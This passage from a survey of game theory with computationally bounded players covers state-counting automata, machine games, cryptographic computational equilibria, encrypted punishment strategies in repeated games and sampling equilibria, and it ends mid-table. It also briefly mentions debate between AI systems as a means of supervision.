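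Ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player wants to switch machines at the start, so it still allows cooperation. Suppose each machine defects in the first two rounds, cooperates from then on, and starts over if the other player departs from this pattern. It uses all three of its states. A player who defects whenever the other machine cooperates gets 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.33, which is less than the average of 3 from following the pattern. No machine with fewer than three states can get through the opening and then cooperate forever. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But from round 3 onwards both players would like to drop the two defecting states, so the pair isn't a solution in Rubinstein's stricter sense.

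Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, find that the conditions for Nash equilibrium in this model restrict payoffs considerably. When states carry no penalty, finite automata can sustain nearly every combination of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1, because players lose nothing by keeping punishments they never use. In what the paper calls a "striking discontinuity", a penalty on states removes most of these combinations, even if it is too small to outweigh any difference in payoffs.

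The result depends on what players can choose. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if using memory reduces a player's payoff and players can randomise over automata, they can again reach the full set of equilibrium payoffs. The result also depends on measuring a machine's complexity by its number of states, which Rubinstein calls naive. For example, this measure doesn't reflect how complicated the machine's transition rule is.

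### Programs that pay for their running time

In the machine games of Halpern and Pass, players choose Turing machines, and the charge can depend on what the machine does with a particular input. Each player i has a type tᵢ, which is the player's private information and the input to their machine Mᵢ. A complexity function assigns a number cᵢ to the machine, the input and any coin tosses it uses. This number can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or a mixture of these. Player i's payoff is

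uᵢ(types, actions, complexities).

A player's payoff can depend on the complexity of every player's machine, so a player may care about being faster than a rival. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, except that players choose machines instead of strategies.

One of their examples has a single player, who receives a random odd number and must say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number. In another version, the number is about 2¹⁰⁰, and the player loses 2 for using any machine that takes more than a minimal amount of time. Testing the number then earns a net 0, so the player does better by passing and earning 1.

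Guessing is worse still. About 3% of odd numbers of that size are prime, so a player who always answers "composite" loses about 27 on average. Passing is therefore the only best response. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in a thousand is prime, so always answering "composite" earns more than passing and requires no calculation.

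In this example, unlike in ordinary games, the strategy that is best on average is not best for every input that can occur. The machine that is best on average passes on every input, but when the input is prime, a machine that simply prints "prime" earns 2 and takes almost no time. The player can't take advantage of this without first finding out which numbers are prime. This complicates any attempt to require good decisions at every point of a game when computation lowers a player's payoff.

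Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam proposed shrinking payoffs as computing time passes, instead of subtracting an amount for computation. If δ is slightly below 1, a payoff that takes t steps to earn is worth δᵗ times its original value. With δ = 0.999, a correct answer worth 2 is better than an immediate 1 only if it takes fewer than 693 steps. Discounting can create an equilibrium where there was none. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, either can always do better by naming a larger number. With discounting, this eventually stops being worthwhile, because longer numbers take more time to write.

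### A game that loses its equilibrium

Penalties for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass give rock-paper-scissors as an example. The winner gets 1 from the loser, and a draw gives both players 0. Without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always plays the same action, and 2 for using one that randomises.

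The game has no equilibrium. Suppose it had one in which player 1 randomised. Before charges, player 1's expected payoff would be an average of what rock, paper and scissors each earn against player 2. At least one of the three earns no less than this average, and always playing it lowers the charge by 1, so player 1 would switch. The same argument applies to player 2, so neither player can randomise in equilibrium. If both play fixed actions, at least one of them isn't winning and would do better by switching to the action that beats the other player's. The proof works for any positive difference between the charges for randomising and for playing a fixed action.

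Rock-paper-scissors can lack an equilibrium even when randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Suppose machines can toss fair coins, and only steps after the first 10,000 reduce the payoff. A machine that stops within 10,000 steps can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it can't play each action with probability exactly one third. A machine that runs longer has its payoff reduced, and some fixed action would do at least as well without the reduction. In equilibrium, both players would therefore use machines that stop within 10,000 steps and play the three actions with slightly unequal probabilities. Each player could then find an action that earns more than 0 on average against the other, so both would have to earn more than 0 in equilibrium. This is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss.

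In this version players can come extremely close to an equilibrium. They can toss a coin twice, assign one action to each of three of the four possible results, and try again if the fourth comes up. The chance of still having no action after 5,000 tries is one in 4⁵⁰⁰⁰, so stopping there gives an ε-equilibrium with a tiny ε.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if the computation used to randomise doesn't affect payoffs. Players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and may mix them at random, and the only computation counted in the payoffs is that of the machines drawn. The sets of possible inputs must be finite, and the probabilities and payoffs must be computable. The players then face a finite table of payoffs, so Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium. The rest of the proof shows that a Turing machine can reproduce the probabilities in some equilibrium, which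 isn't obvious because they may be irrational.

A game can still have an equilibrium when generating randomness lowers a player's payoff, since players can use sequences that their opponents won't bother to predict. Professional tennis players vary their serves but switch sides too often, according to a study that Halpern and Pass cite. In their simplified version of tennis, the receiver either guesses where each serve will go, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or doesn't guess. The server uses a program that stretches a few random bits into a long sequence. If a receiver with limited computing power can predict at most 50.1% of the serves, guessing gains at most 0.2 on average over a hundred serves. If the computation needed to predict the sequence lowers the receiver's payoff by more than that, the receiver doesn't try, and the server has no reason to randomise better.

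### Cooperating because counting costs something

Halpern and Pass also use machine games to explain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their machines receive the other player's last move before each choice. Tit for tat only copies that move, so Halpern and Pass treat it as needing no memory. Any machine that uses memory has at least α deducted from its payoff. A payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1.

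The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round, N, and then defect. This gains 2δᴺ but requires memory to track the round, so it brings no net gain if the charge for that memory, α, is at least 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, a charge of 0.70 is enough for ten rounds, and 0.0001 is more than enough for a hundred, because the gain from the last round is discounted so heavily. Without discounting, the charge has to be at least 2 in a game of any length.

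A machine without memory could still defect at random. But it can't tell the last round from the one before, so it is at least as likely to defect for the first time in round N − 1 as in round N. Halpern and Pass use harsher payoffs than those in this report's examples: 3 for mutual cooperation, −3 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. A player who defects before the last round gains 2 and then loses at least 6 in the next round. With at least three rounds, the risk of defecting too early outweighs the possible gain at the end, so the pair of tit-for-tat machines is a Nash equilibrium.

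Rubinstein's model rejects tit for tat and Halpern and Pass's model supports it, mainly because they measure complexity differently. Rubinstein counts the states of a finite automaton. Tit for tat has two, and the one that punishes defection is never used when both players cooperate, so a player can reduce complexity by dropping it. For Halpern and Pass, a program that copies its input already has the lowest possible complexity, so removing the threat to retaliate doesn't reduce it. Whether cooperation survives a penalty for complexity therefore depends on whether being ready to retaliate adds complexity.

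Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment in which players see a counter of the rounds remaining. If people defect more at the end with the counter than without it, remembering the round number probably takes effort.

### The same rule at every decision

In Seven's simple Nash equilibrium, a player chooses one set of probabilities over a few modes of behaviour and must use it at every decision. In the three-move centipede described earlier, this restriction kept player 1 from passing first and taking later. The idea also works in the six-move version.

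Suppose player 1 always passes and player 2 passes with probability q at each of moves 2, 4 and 6. Player 2's expected payoff is

0.80(1 − q) + 3.20q(1 − q) + 12.80q²(1 − q) + 6.40q³.

This average rises with q and reaches 6.40 at q = 1. If player 2 has a 10% chance of taking the 12.80 at move 6, it must also have a 10% chance of taking at moves 2 and 4, and the average falls to 6.07. Player 1 also does best by always passing, so passing to the end is a simple Nash equilibrium.

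For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* uses two modes. One follows grim trigger, and the other does the opposite of what grim trigger prescribes. A player follows grim trigger with the same probability in every round. With H rounds, the pair in which both always follow it is a simple Nash equilibrium if and only if

(H − 1)(3 − 1) ≥ 2(5 − 3),

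which holds for three or more rounds. In the ten-round game, a player who departs from grim trigger with a very small probability is about equally likely to do so first in any of the ten rounds. On average, 4.5 rounds remain after the departure. The player gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each remaining round, or 9 in total.

Cooperation in Seven's example depends on grim trigger being one of the two modes, and on players having to use the same probabilities throughout. If the modes were instead "cooperate" and "defect", players couldn't respond to each other. Defecting would then earn more in every round, and mutual defection would be the only simple Nash equilibrium.

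An equilibrium is also harder to guarantee than with ordinary strategies. Because one probability affects several decisions, a player's best response can jump as the other player's behaviour changes. An equilibrium always exists if players may first choose their probabilities at random and then keep them for the whole game, but otherwise it may not.

### What a charge does that a limit doesn't

A limit on memory rules out deviations no matter how much a player would gain from them. If all the payoffs in the ten-round game were a hundred times larger, a nine-state player still couldn't cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. But a charge of 2 for using memory would no longer deter the final defection, which would gain 200. Raising the stakes in an experiment could therefore help show whether players can't count the rounds or don't find it worth the effort. Showing them a counter wouldn't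 distinguish these explanations, because it would help both kinds of player to defect at the end.

A penalty for each state also applies to the states used to threaten punishment, even if the punishment never happens. Suppose each state reduces a player's payoff by c in the ten-round game. A machine that defects only in round 10 has eight more states than grim trigger and gains 2 before the penalty, so it isn't worth using once c exceeds 0.25. But a machine that always cooperates has one state fewer than grim trigger and earns the same 30 against it, so switching to it saves c. The pair of grim triggers therefore isn't an equilibrium for any positive c, even one large enough to prevent the final defection. Under a nine-state limit, the unused punishment state doesn't reduce payoffs, so players have no reason to remove it.

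Mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium whether the number of states is limited or extra states reduce a player's payoff, because a machine that always defects has only one state and is a best response to another machine like it. More generally, a limit on the number of states leaves only finitely many different machines, so an equilibrium always exists if players can randomise over them without restriction. If computation instead reduces payoffs, an equilibrium is guaranteed only under further conditions, such as that randomising does not itself reduce them.

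Machine games can represent a limit as a penalty that is zero up to some machine size and prohibitive beyond it. They can also combine limits with gradual penalties, for example by penalizing players only for memory used beyond a fixed amount. In all these models, any penalty is for running a strategy, not for finding the best one.

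## What is stable when deviations must be computable in polynomial time?

A player limited to nine states cannot count to ten, which any computer can do. Cryptography depends on a much looser limit. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may have a fast computer and a large memory, but recovering the message without the key seems to take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the key. When players are limited to polynomial time, one can hide a fact from another who has all the information needed to work it out.

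### A sequence of growing games

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives a simple example that uses a one-way permutation, a function f that rearranges the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist. Player 1 picks an n-bit string x and sends f(x) to player 2, who tries to guess x. Player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if the guess is correct and loses 1 to player 1 otherwise.

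With unlimited computation, player 2 wins in every Nash equilibrium, because each f(x) comes from only one x. If both players can use only polynomial-time programs, picking a string at random is stable for both. Player 2 then wins with probability 1/2ⁿ, and no polynomial-time program can raise that probability by more than a negligible amount.

The argument works only if n grows, because for any fixed n a program could in principle look up the right answer in a table. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) therefore defines equilibrium for a sequence of games G₁, G₂, …, with the same players throughout and moves that get longer as n increases. Each player chooses one program for the whole sequence, and no single program can contain the tables for every n.

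Write uᵢⁿ for player i's expected payoff in game Gₙ. A profile of polynomial-time programs M is a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every polynomial-time program Mᵢ′, there is a negligible function ε such that for all n,

uᵢⁿ(Mᵢ′, M₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢⁿ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) + ε(n).

This looks like an epsilon-equilibrium, except that ε may differ from one deviation to another. It has to differ because a polynomial can be very large. For example, a program that tries n⁵⁰ strings finds x every time until n reaches about 440, when 2ⁿ overtakes n⁵⁰. Setting ε to zero would not work either, because a program that spends a little longer trying to find x usually does a little better, so there is often no best polynomial-time program.

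Restricting players to polynomial-time deviations does not make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma with T rounds. A player facing a grim trigger can count to T in polynomial time and defect in the last round, and the gain of 2 is not negligible. Always passing in a centipede game is unstable for the same reason.

Ignoring negligible gains does allow a little cooperation, though. Suppose each player defects with probability h in each round until someone defects, after which both defect for good. Waiting one more round before defecting changes a player's expected payoff by 2 − 7h + 4h². This is zero when h is (7 − √17)/8, or about 0.36. A program can approximate this probability very closely by tossing coins.

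With this h, players are indifferent about when to defect, except that in the last round they prefer to defect with certainty. They reach that round without a defection with probability 0.41 to the power T − 1. The best deviation therefore gains about 0.0003 in the ten-round game, and the gain shrinks exponentially as T grows. The profile is a computational Nash equilibrium, although players who always defect in the last round would unravel it. Players gain little from it, since both cooperate for 0.7 rounds on average and each earns 12.56 over ten rounds instead of 10.

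### From envelopes to codes

Suppose player 1 puts a 0 or a 1 in a sealed envelope, and player 2 then names 0 or 1. Finally, player 1 either opens the envelope or destroys it. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if she opens it and the numbers differ, and loses 1 otherwise. In one equilibrium, both players choose their numbers at random and player 1 always opens the envelope.

Players who are far apart can replace the envelope with a commitment scheme. Player 1 computes a string from her chosen number and a random key, and sends player 2 the string. She later reveals the number by sending the key. The string fixes the number, so she can't change it, but no polynomial-time program can tell strings for 0 from strings for 1 with more than a negligible advantage. A player 2 with unlimited time could work out the number from the string and would never lose.

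In Halpern and colleagues' terms, the sequence of games with longer and longer strings represents the envelope game. This means that three conditions hold:

- Each way of playing a large game corresponds to a way of playing the small one, with the same order of moves and the same payoffs.
- Each strategy in the small game has a polynomial-time counterpart that leads to the same results with almost the same probabilities.
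- If one player switches from a counterpart to any other polynomial-time program, no efficient test can tell the results from those of some strategy in the small game.

They prove that if a profile is a Nash equilibrium of the small game, its counterpart is a computational Nash equilibrium of the sequence. Suppose some program gained a non-negligible amount by deviating. By the third condition, its results would be indistinguishable from those of a deviation in the small game, where no deviation gains anything. But one could tell the two apart by comparing their average payoffs over many plays, which contradicts the third condition.

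The theorem lets people analyse a protocol in two steps. A cryptographer shows that the protocol represents a small game, and a game theorist finds the equilibria of that game without considering the cryptography. Whenever the theorem's conditions hold, a computational Nash equilibrium exists, because the small game always has a Nash equilibrium.

Some computational equilibria have no counterpart in the small game. For example, suppose the payoffs change so that both players get 1 if their numbers match, 0 if they don't, and −1 if player 1 destroys the envelope. With real envelopes, player 2 can't adapt to a number that player 1 chooses at random, so they match only half the time. With a commitment scheme, player 1 can choose the number at random but use a key that player 2 already knows, so player 2 reads the number and always matches it.

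The theorem still leaves players a reason to try breaking codes. In *Pseudo-Equilibria*, Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) object that even a polynomial-time player does slightly better by trying to guess a hidden number. They propose pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which compares average payoffs over a limited number of plays.

### Why repeated games can be hard to solve

In repeated games, polynomial time matters for another reason. By the folk theorem, patient players in a game that never ends can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the most they can get when everyone else tries to keep it low. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever.

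Many equilibria are available, and finding one is easy with two players. But *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that with three players, even working out the punishment can be too hard.

The example uses a map of n points, some joined by lines. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and one of three colours. Player 3 picks one of these players and guesses which point that player named. Player 3 gets 1 for a right guess, and also gets 1 if the other two give the same point different colours or give two joined points the same colour.

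If the whole map can be coloured so that joined points always differ, players 1 and 2 can follow that colouring and name points at random. Player 3 then gets 1/n on average. If there is no such colouring, player 3 can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Anyone who could compute the harshest punishment accurately could therefore tell whether the map has such a colouring, which is NP-hard.

Finding an equilibrium without knowing the harshest punishment is also hard. To show this, Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer, who names one of the two players and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer the amount by which the suggested action would have done better, or receives the difference from the kibitzer if it would have done worse. There are no other payoffs.

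In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can name player 1, suggest defecting and collect 5 − 3 = 2. All three players can guarantee themselves at least 0 in every round, and the payoffs add up to 0, so each gets exactly 0 in equilibrium. The two original players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round, since otherwise the kibitzer could collect more than 0. In the dilemma, that means always defecting, even though the game never ends.

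Finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is at least as hard as finding one for a two-player game played once. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient general method exists for the two-player problem. The result also covers approximate equilibria, in which a player can gain by deviating, but by at most one over a fixed power of the game's size. Borgs and colleagues conclude that no efficient, general method of playing repeated games with three or more players can always be a best response to itself.

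### A punishment planned in code

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but change two of its assumptions. The proof allows arbitrary deviations and has players choose each move using only the public record of past moves. Halpern and colleagues allow only deviations that can be computed in polynomial time, and they let players remember private information, such as the results of coin tosses. With these changes, an efficient algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium.

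The strategies rely on a correlated punishment, in which the punishers choose their moves together at random. An efficient algorithm can find the best correlated punishment, whereas the best punishment with independent choices may be hard to find. But the punishers need to share random numbers that the deviator doesn't know, and they have no private way to communicate, so they send encrypted messages through their moves.

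The strategies use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a player's public key, but only that player has the secret key needed to read it. They have three phases:

1. **Follow the sequence.** The players repeat a fixed sequence of moves that gives each of them about their minimax payoff or more.
2. **Share a secret.** If a player deviates, each of the others creates a public key and a secret key. They divide their available actions into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and spell out their public keys move by move. One punisher then picks a random number, called the seed, encrypts it with each of the other punishers' public keys, and spells out the results in the same way.
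3. **Punish together.** The punishers feed the seed into a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that no efficient test can tell from random ones. They use these numbers to pick a joint move in every round from then on.

The deviator sees every public key and encrypted message. A small game shows why the encryption matters. Two punishers each choose left or right, and the deviator guesses a side. The deviator gets 0 if both punishers choose the other side, and 1 otherwise.

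| How the punishers choose | Deviator's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a separate coin | 0.75 |
| Both follow one coin that the deviator can't see | 0.50 |
| Both follow one coin that the deviator can predict | 1.00 |

Punishers who share a secret coin can punish a deviator more harshly, but if the deviator can read the coin, the punishers do worse than they would without coordinating. Similarly, a deviator who broke the encryption could compute the punishers' next joint move in every round and choose the best reply.

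To prove that a polynomial-time deviator can't do this, Halpern and colleagues start from an ideal punishment with truly random numbers and replace one part at a time. First they use pseudorandom numbers but keep the seed out of the messages. Then they send the seed in encrypted form. If the deviator's average payoff rose noticeably at either step, running the deviator's program many times and comparing the averages would distinguish the pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones in the first case and break the encryption in the second. The proof assumes only that secure public-key encryption exists.

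The same idea works against the kibitzer. The two original players can draw their joint moves from a correlated equilibrium of their game, where a mediator picks a joint move at random and tells each player only their own part, and neither gains by playing something else. The kibitzer therefore gains nothing on average from suggesting another action. In the proof by Borgs and colleagues, the kibitzer can work out from past moves how likely each action is in the next round, but here the past moves contain that information only in encrypted form.

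Gains from deviating are small in this equilibrium, but not negligible. A deviator may gain throughout the second phase, before the punishment starts. Halpern and colleagues make this gain as small as one over any chosen polynomial by assuming that players are patient enough, much as Radner made the gain from the last round small by averaging it over a long game.

### Punishing without hurting yourself

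Punishing a player forever may also hurt the punishers. If it does, they would rather return to the agreed sequence, so their threat is not credible, like the chain's threat to fight the shop. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a computational version of subgame perfection.

They have to consider more than the history of moves, because what a program does next can depend on its private memory. A deviating program might also have changed its own memory in any way. Their definition therefore covers every combination of a history h and a set m of memory contents of polynomial length. A profile is a computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if, for every sequence of such situations in larger and larger games, every player i and every polynomial-time program Mᵢ′,

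pᵢ(Mᵢ′, M₋ᵢ | h, m) ≤ pᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ | h, m) + ε

once the games are large enough. Here pᵢ is player i's average payoff from that point on, with later rounds counting for less, and ε can shrink as the games grow.

Considering every possible memory means covering odd cases, such as a punisher who is due to use the seed but has no record of it. The punisher then takes a fixed default action until the punishment is over.

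The second difficulty is that once a public key is part of the history, some program has the matching secret key built into it. The definition includes that program even if nobody can find it. Similarly, in the one-way permutation game, for every message f(x) there is a short program that prints x. It wins for certain after that message, although no single program does well after every message.

Halpern and colleagues deal with both problems by making the punishment temporary. After a set number of rounds, the players return to the agreed sequence. If someone deviates again, the players choose new keys and a new seed, so a program with an old key built in can exploit one punishment but has no advantage in the next. Ending the punishment also limits the punishers' own losses, so they are willing to carry it out.

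The punishment must be long enough that repeated deviation gains little, but short enough that a player with the key built in also gains little. Suppose no player's payoff varies by more than 1 between rounds, the minimax payoff is 0, and sharing the seed takes 1,000 rounds. If the punishment lasts another 100,000 rounds, a player who deviates at every opportunity gains at most 1,000 in every 101,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round. A player with the key built in might gain 1 in each of those 101,000 rounds, but if players value each round at 99.99999% of the one before, this adds only about 0.01 to their average payoff. A punisher could gain no more than this by refusing to punish.

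For any polynomial, an efficient algorithm can find strategies in which no player gains more than one over that polynomial by deviating, but the players must be extremely patient. A player who knows the key could gain up to 100,000 times the most that is at stake in a single round, and this counts as small only because the gain is averaged over an even longer future.

### Testing only what the players expect to happen

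Other definitions are weaker than computational subgame perfection. In *Games For Exchanging Information*, Kol and Naor study secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret so that players can recover it only by pooling their shares. Each player wants to learn the secret and would prefer to be the only one who does, so in the last round a player can gain by receiving the others' messages without sending one.

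Earlier protocols prevented this by hiding which round was the last, some of them with encryption. Kol and Naor point out that the encrypted protocols have a tiny chance of running for so long that any player could break the encryption used in the first round. At that point nobody has a reason to cooperate, so cooperation unravels back to round 1, as it does in a game with a known last round.

In an approximate Nash equilibrium, a player may be able to gain a lot by deviating after some history, as long as that history is unlikely enough. Everlasting equilibrium rules this out by requiring players' strategies to remain best responses after every history that can occur when everyone follows the protocol. Any exact Nash equilibrium already meets this requirement, because a player who could gain by deviating after such a history could also gain on average from the start.

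In the T-round dilemma with random defections, a player who is sure to defect in the last round gets 1.64 more there than one who cooperates. The profile is therefore not an everlasting equilibrium, even if the players almost never reach that round. The chain's threat to fight still passes the test, because the shop never enters when both follow their strategies.

Kol and Naor avoid encryption in their own scheme. The dealer gives players shares of different lengths, and because players don't know how long the others' shares are, they can't tell which round will be the last. The scheme works even if players have unlimited computing power.

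### When a bad reply is not a threat

Gradwohl and colleagues start by observing that a player can respond badly without threatening anyone. In the one-way permutation game, player 2 could always win by inverting f. Player 2's failure to do so doesn't threaten player 1, who relies on it. Requiring the best possible reply to every message would rule out almost every cryptographic protocol, but requiring good replies only to most messages would be too weak.

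They show the weakness by changing the game. If player 1's message and player 2's reply are both strings of zeros, each player gets 2. If only one is a string of zeros, each gets −2. In all other cases the original rules apply. If both players choose at random from the other strings, player 1 nearly always wins and gets about 1. Player 2's strategy is nearly optimal for all but one of the possible messages.

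But that one message matters, because player 1 can choose to send it. Player 2 would then get 2 by replying with zeros and −2 by replying with anything else. Player 1 should therefore expect zeros and collect 2 instead of 1. Only player 2's empty threat to reply with some other string keeps player 1 from sending the message.

Gradwohl and colleagues define empty threats by working backwards from the end of the game. A player faces an empty threat if they could do better by changing their current move, assuming that nobody responds to empty threats later, whether or not the player makes the change. A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat.

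This rules out the chain's threat and player 2's threat in the modified permutation game. In games without ties, it always leads to the same course of play as some subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the six-move centipede still ends at move 1. But players' plans for the rest of the game can differ, and player 2 may, for instance, plan to pass at move 6, because correcting that mistake would not make player 1 want to pass at move 1.

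For polynomial-time players, Gradwohl and colleagues allow for small errors and sum the threats a player faces across all histories in a round, because many tiny threats can add up to a large one. They assume that players choose their programs before the game and can't replace them later. Their definition covers two players who move in turn and see each other's moves. Halpern and colleagues' computational subgame perfection is more demanding, since it also checks for mistakes that threaten no one.

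### Choosing an equilibrium without a mediator

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* deals with built-in secrets differently. Sequential equilibrium extends subgame perfection to games with hidden information by requiring players to do their best on average over the situations they can't tell apart. In the computational version, Halpern and colleagues group together situations that no efficient program can tell apart. After seeing a commitment to 0, a player would do better with a program that acts as if the committed value is 0, but the same program does badly after a commitment to 1, so it has no advantage on average.

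They prove that sequential equilibria carry over from a small game to the sequence that represents it, provided players in the small game remember what they knew and did. One application is to replace a mediator. Suppose two players want to pick one of two equilibria with equal probability, as a mediator could do for them. They number the equilibria 0 and 1, and then:

1. Player 1 commits to 0 or 1.
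2. Player 2 announces 0 or 1.
3. Player 1 reveals the committed number.
4. They play equilibrium 0 if the two numbers match and equilibrium 1 if they differ.

Neither player can bias the result if the other chooses at random. If player 1 refuses to reveal the number, both players play whichever equilibrium is worst for player 1. Since this is also an equilibrium, player 2 has no reason to abandon the punishment. An earlier protocol, published in 2000, instead held a deviator to the minimax payoff, which could also hurt the punisher.

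Gradwohl and colleagues had already shown how to replace the mediator without empty threats, but only when no other mixture of equilibria would be better for both players. The later protocol doesn't need this condition and also works with more than two players. Both protocols can only choose among Nash equilibria, while a mediator can sometimes do more by giving each player private advice that would not be a Nash equilibrium if everyone could see it.

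### Good decisions while computing

When computation lowers a player's payoff, each step of a calculation becomes a decision. A player may start a long calculation and learn halfway through that it isn't worth finishing. A Nash equilibrium requires only that the player's program be the best choice on average at the start. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, also require good decisions along the way, including in states that the program doesn't reach in equilibrium.

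In this model, a player knows only what the current state of their Turing machine records. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing what to know and what to forget, and forgetting can be rational if using memory lowers the player's payoff enough. This leads to two versions of sequential equilibrium. In the first, players choose a machine at the start and can't change it, but the machine must be optimal even in unexpected situations. In the second, players can reconsider their choice at every state and switch machines.

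The two versions are equivalent if players never forget anything. They can differ if players forget, although Halpern and Pass show that they are still equivalent under natural assumptions about how computation affects payoffs. If players choose from a finite set of machines, a sequential equilibrium of the first version exists whenever a Nash equilibrium does. But rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium when randomising reduces a player's payoff, so it has no sequential equilibrium either.

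Unlike polynomial-time equilibrium, this approach applies to a single game of fixed size, because each step of computation can affect the payoff directly.

### Debate between AI systems

Some researchers propose supervising advanced AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a less capable judge. Whether honest arguments win may depend on which arguments and rebuttals the debaters can find, and much of the theory models this with limits on computation. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether other models of bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria in the debate game. It also suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AI systems that can make credible commitments, since a threat isn't empty if the system making it is bound to carry it out.

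## What is stable when a player can test a deviation only a limited number of times?

A player who can't calculate what a strategy would earn may still be able to try it. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) introduces an equilibrium for players who know their available actions but not how payoffs depend on what others do. It gives the example of someone new in town who drives each route to work once or twice and then sticks with the fastest. The choice depends partly on luck, because a baseball game may jam the best route on the day of the test. The newcomer then becomes part of the traffic that later newcomers meet.

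### One trial per action

Suppose people in a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. A newcomer tries every action once, each time against a different randomly chosen person. From then on, the newcomer uses the action that earned the most, picking at random if there is a tie. Write α(a) for the share of the population that uses action a, and w(a, α) for the probability that a does best in a newcomer's trials. The shares form a sampling equilibrium if, for every action a,

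w(a, α) = α(a).

Newcomers then choose each action as often as existing players do, so the share of players choosing each action stays the same. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every game with finitely many actions has such an equilibrium.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose a share p of the population cooperates. Cooperating earns a newcomer 3 or 0, and defecting earns 5 or 1. Cooperating therefore does better only if the newcomer meets a cooperator when trying it and a defector when trying to defect. The probability of this is p(1 − p), so equilibrium requires

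p = p(1 − p).

The only solution is p = 0, so everybody defects. Sethi (2000) showed in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* that if some people cooperate at first, their share shrinks towards zero.

With three actions, the result can differ from Nash equilibrium. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people have two books each. Each person values their own books at 1 and the other's at 3, and decides whether to give away none, one or both, with no promise of getting anything in return.

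| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving a book away always lowers the giver's payoff by 1, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody gives anything. But in one sampling equilibrium, about 52% of people give no books, 28% give one and 20% give two. Some newcomers happen to meet a generous partner when they try giving and a stingy one when they try keeping their books, so they conclude that giving brings a higher payoff.

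Giving nothing is also a sampling equilibrium, but a few givers make it unstable. Suppose a small share of the population gives books away. A newcomer tries giving one book once and giving two books once, and so has two chances to meet a giver. Either meeting makes giving look best, so roughly twice that share of newcomers become givers.

Sampling can also eliminate Nash equilibria. Suppose a seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3, and a buyer who values the good at 4 names the highest of these prices they will pay. They trade at the seller's price if the buyer's limit is at least as high. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to name the same number, but Osborne and Rubinstein show that only both naming 3 is a sampling equilibrium. A limit of 1 can do best for a buyer only if the seller they try it against asks 1, and even then higher limits may do equally well. If anyone chooses 1, buyers must therefore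 choose it less often than sellers do. But a price of 1 can do best for a seller only if the buyer they try a price of 2 against has a limit of 1, so sellers can't choose 1 more often than buyers do. Nobody therefore chooses 1, and the same argument then rules out 2.

### More trials

Players may also try each action several times and compare the average payoffs. As the number of trials grows, sampling equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria, although some Nash equilibria are never reached. More trials can also lower players' payoffs. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, both actions earn 0 against an opponent who uses the first action, while against an opponent who uses the second, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. With one trial per action, about 59% of players use the first action and the average payoff is 0.66, but with very many trials, nearly everyone uses the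 first action and the average payoff is close to 0.

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) shows that some cooperation returns in the prisoner's dilemma when players test each action twice instead of once. Suppose almost everyone defects. A newcomer who meets one cooperator in two trials of cooperating earns 3 + 0 = 3, while two trials of defecting usually earn 1 + 1 = 2, and so chooses to cooperate. Each newcomer has two chances to meet a cooperator, so the share of newcomers who choose to cooperate is about twice the share of existing players who do, and cooperation spreads. It stops spreading when cooperators are common enough that newcomers often meet them while testing defection as well.

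With the payoffs used here and random tie-breaking, the share of cooperators settles at these levels:

| Trials per action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
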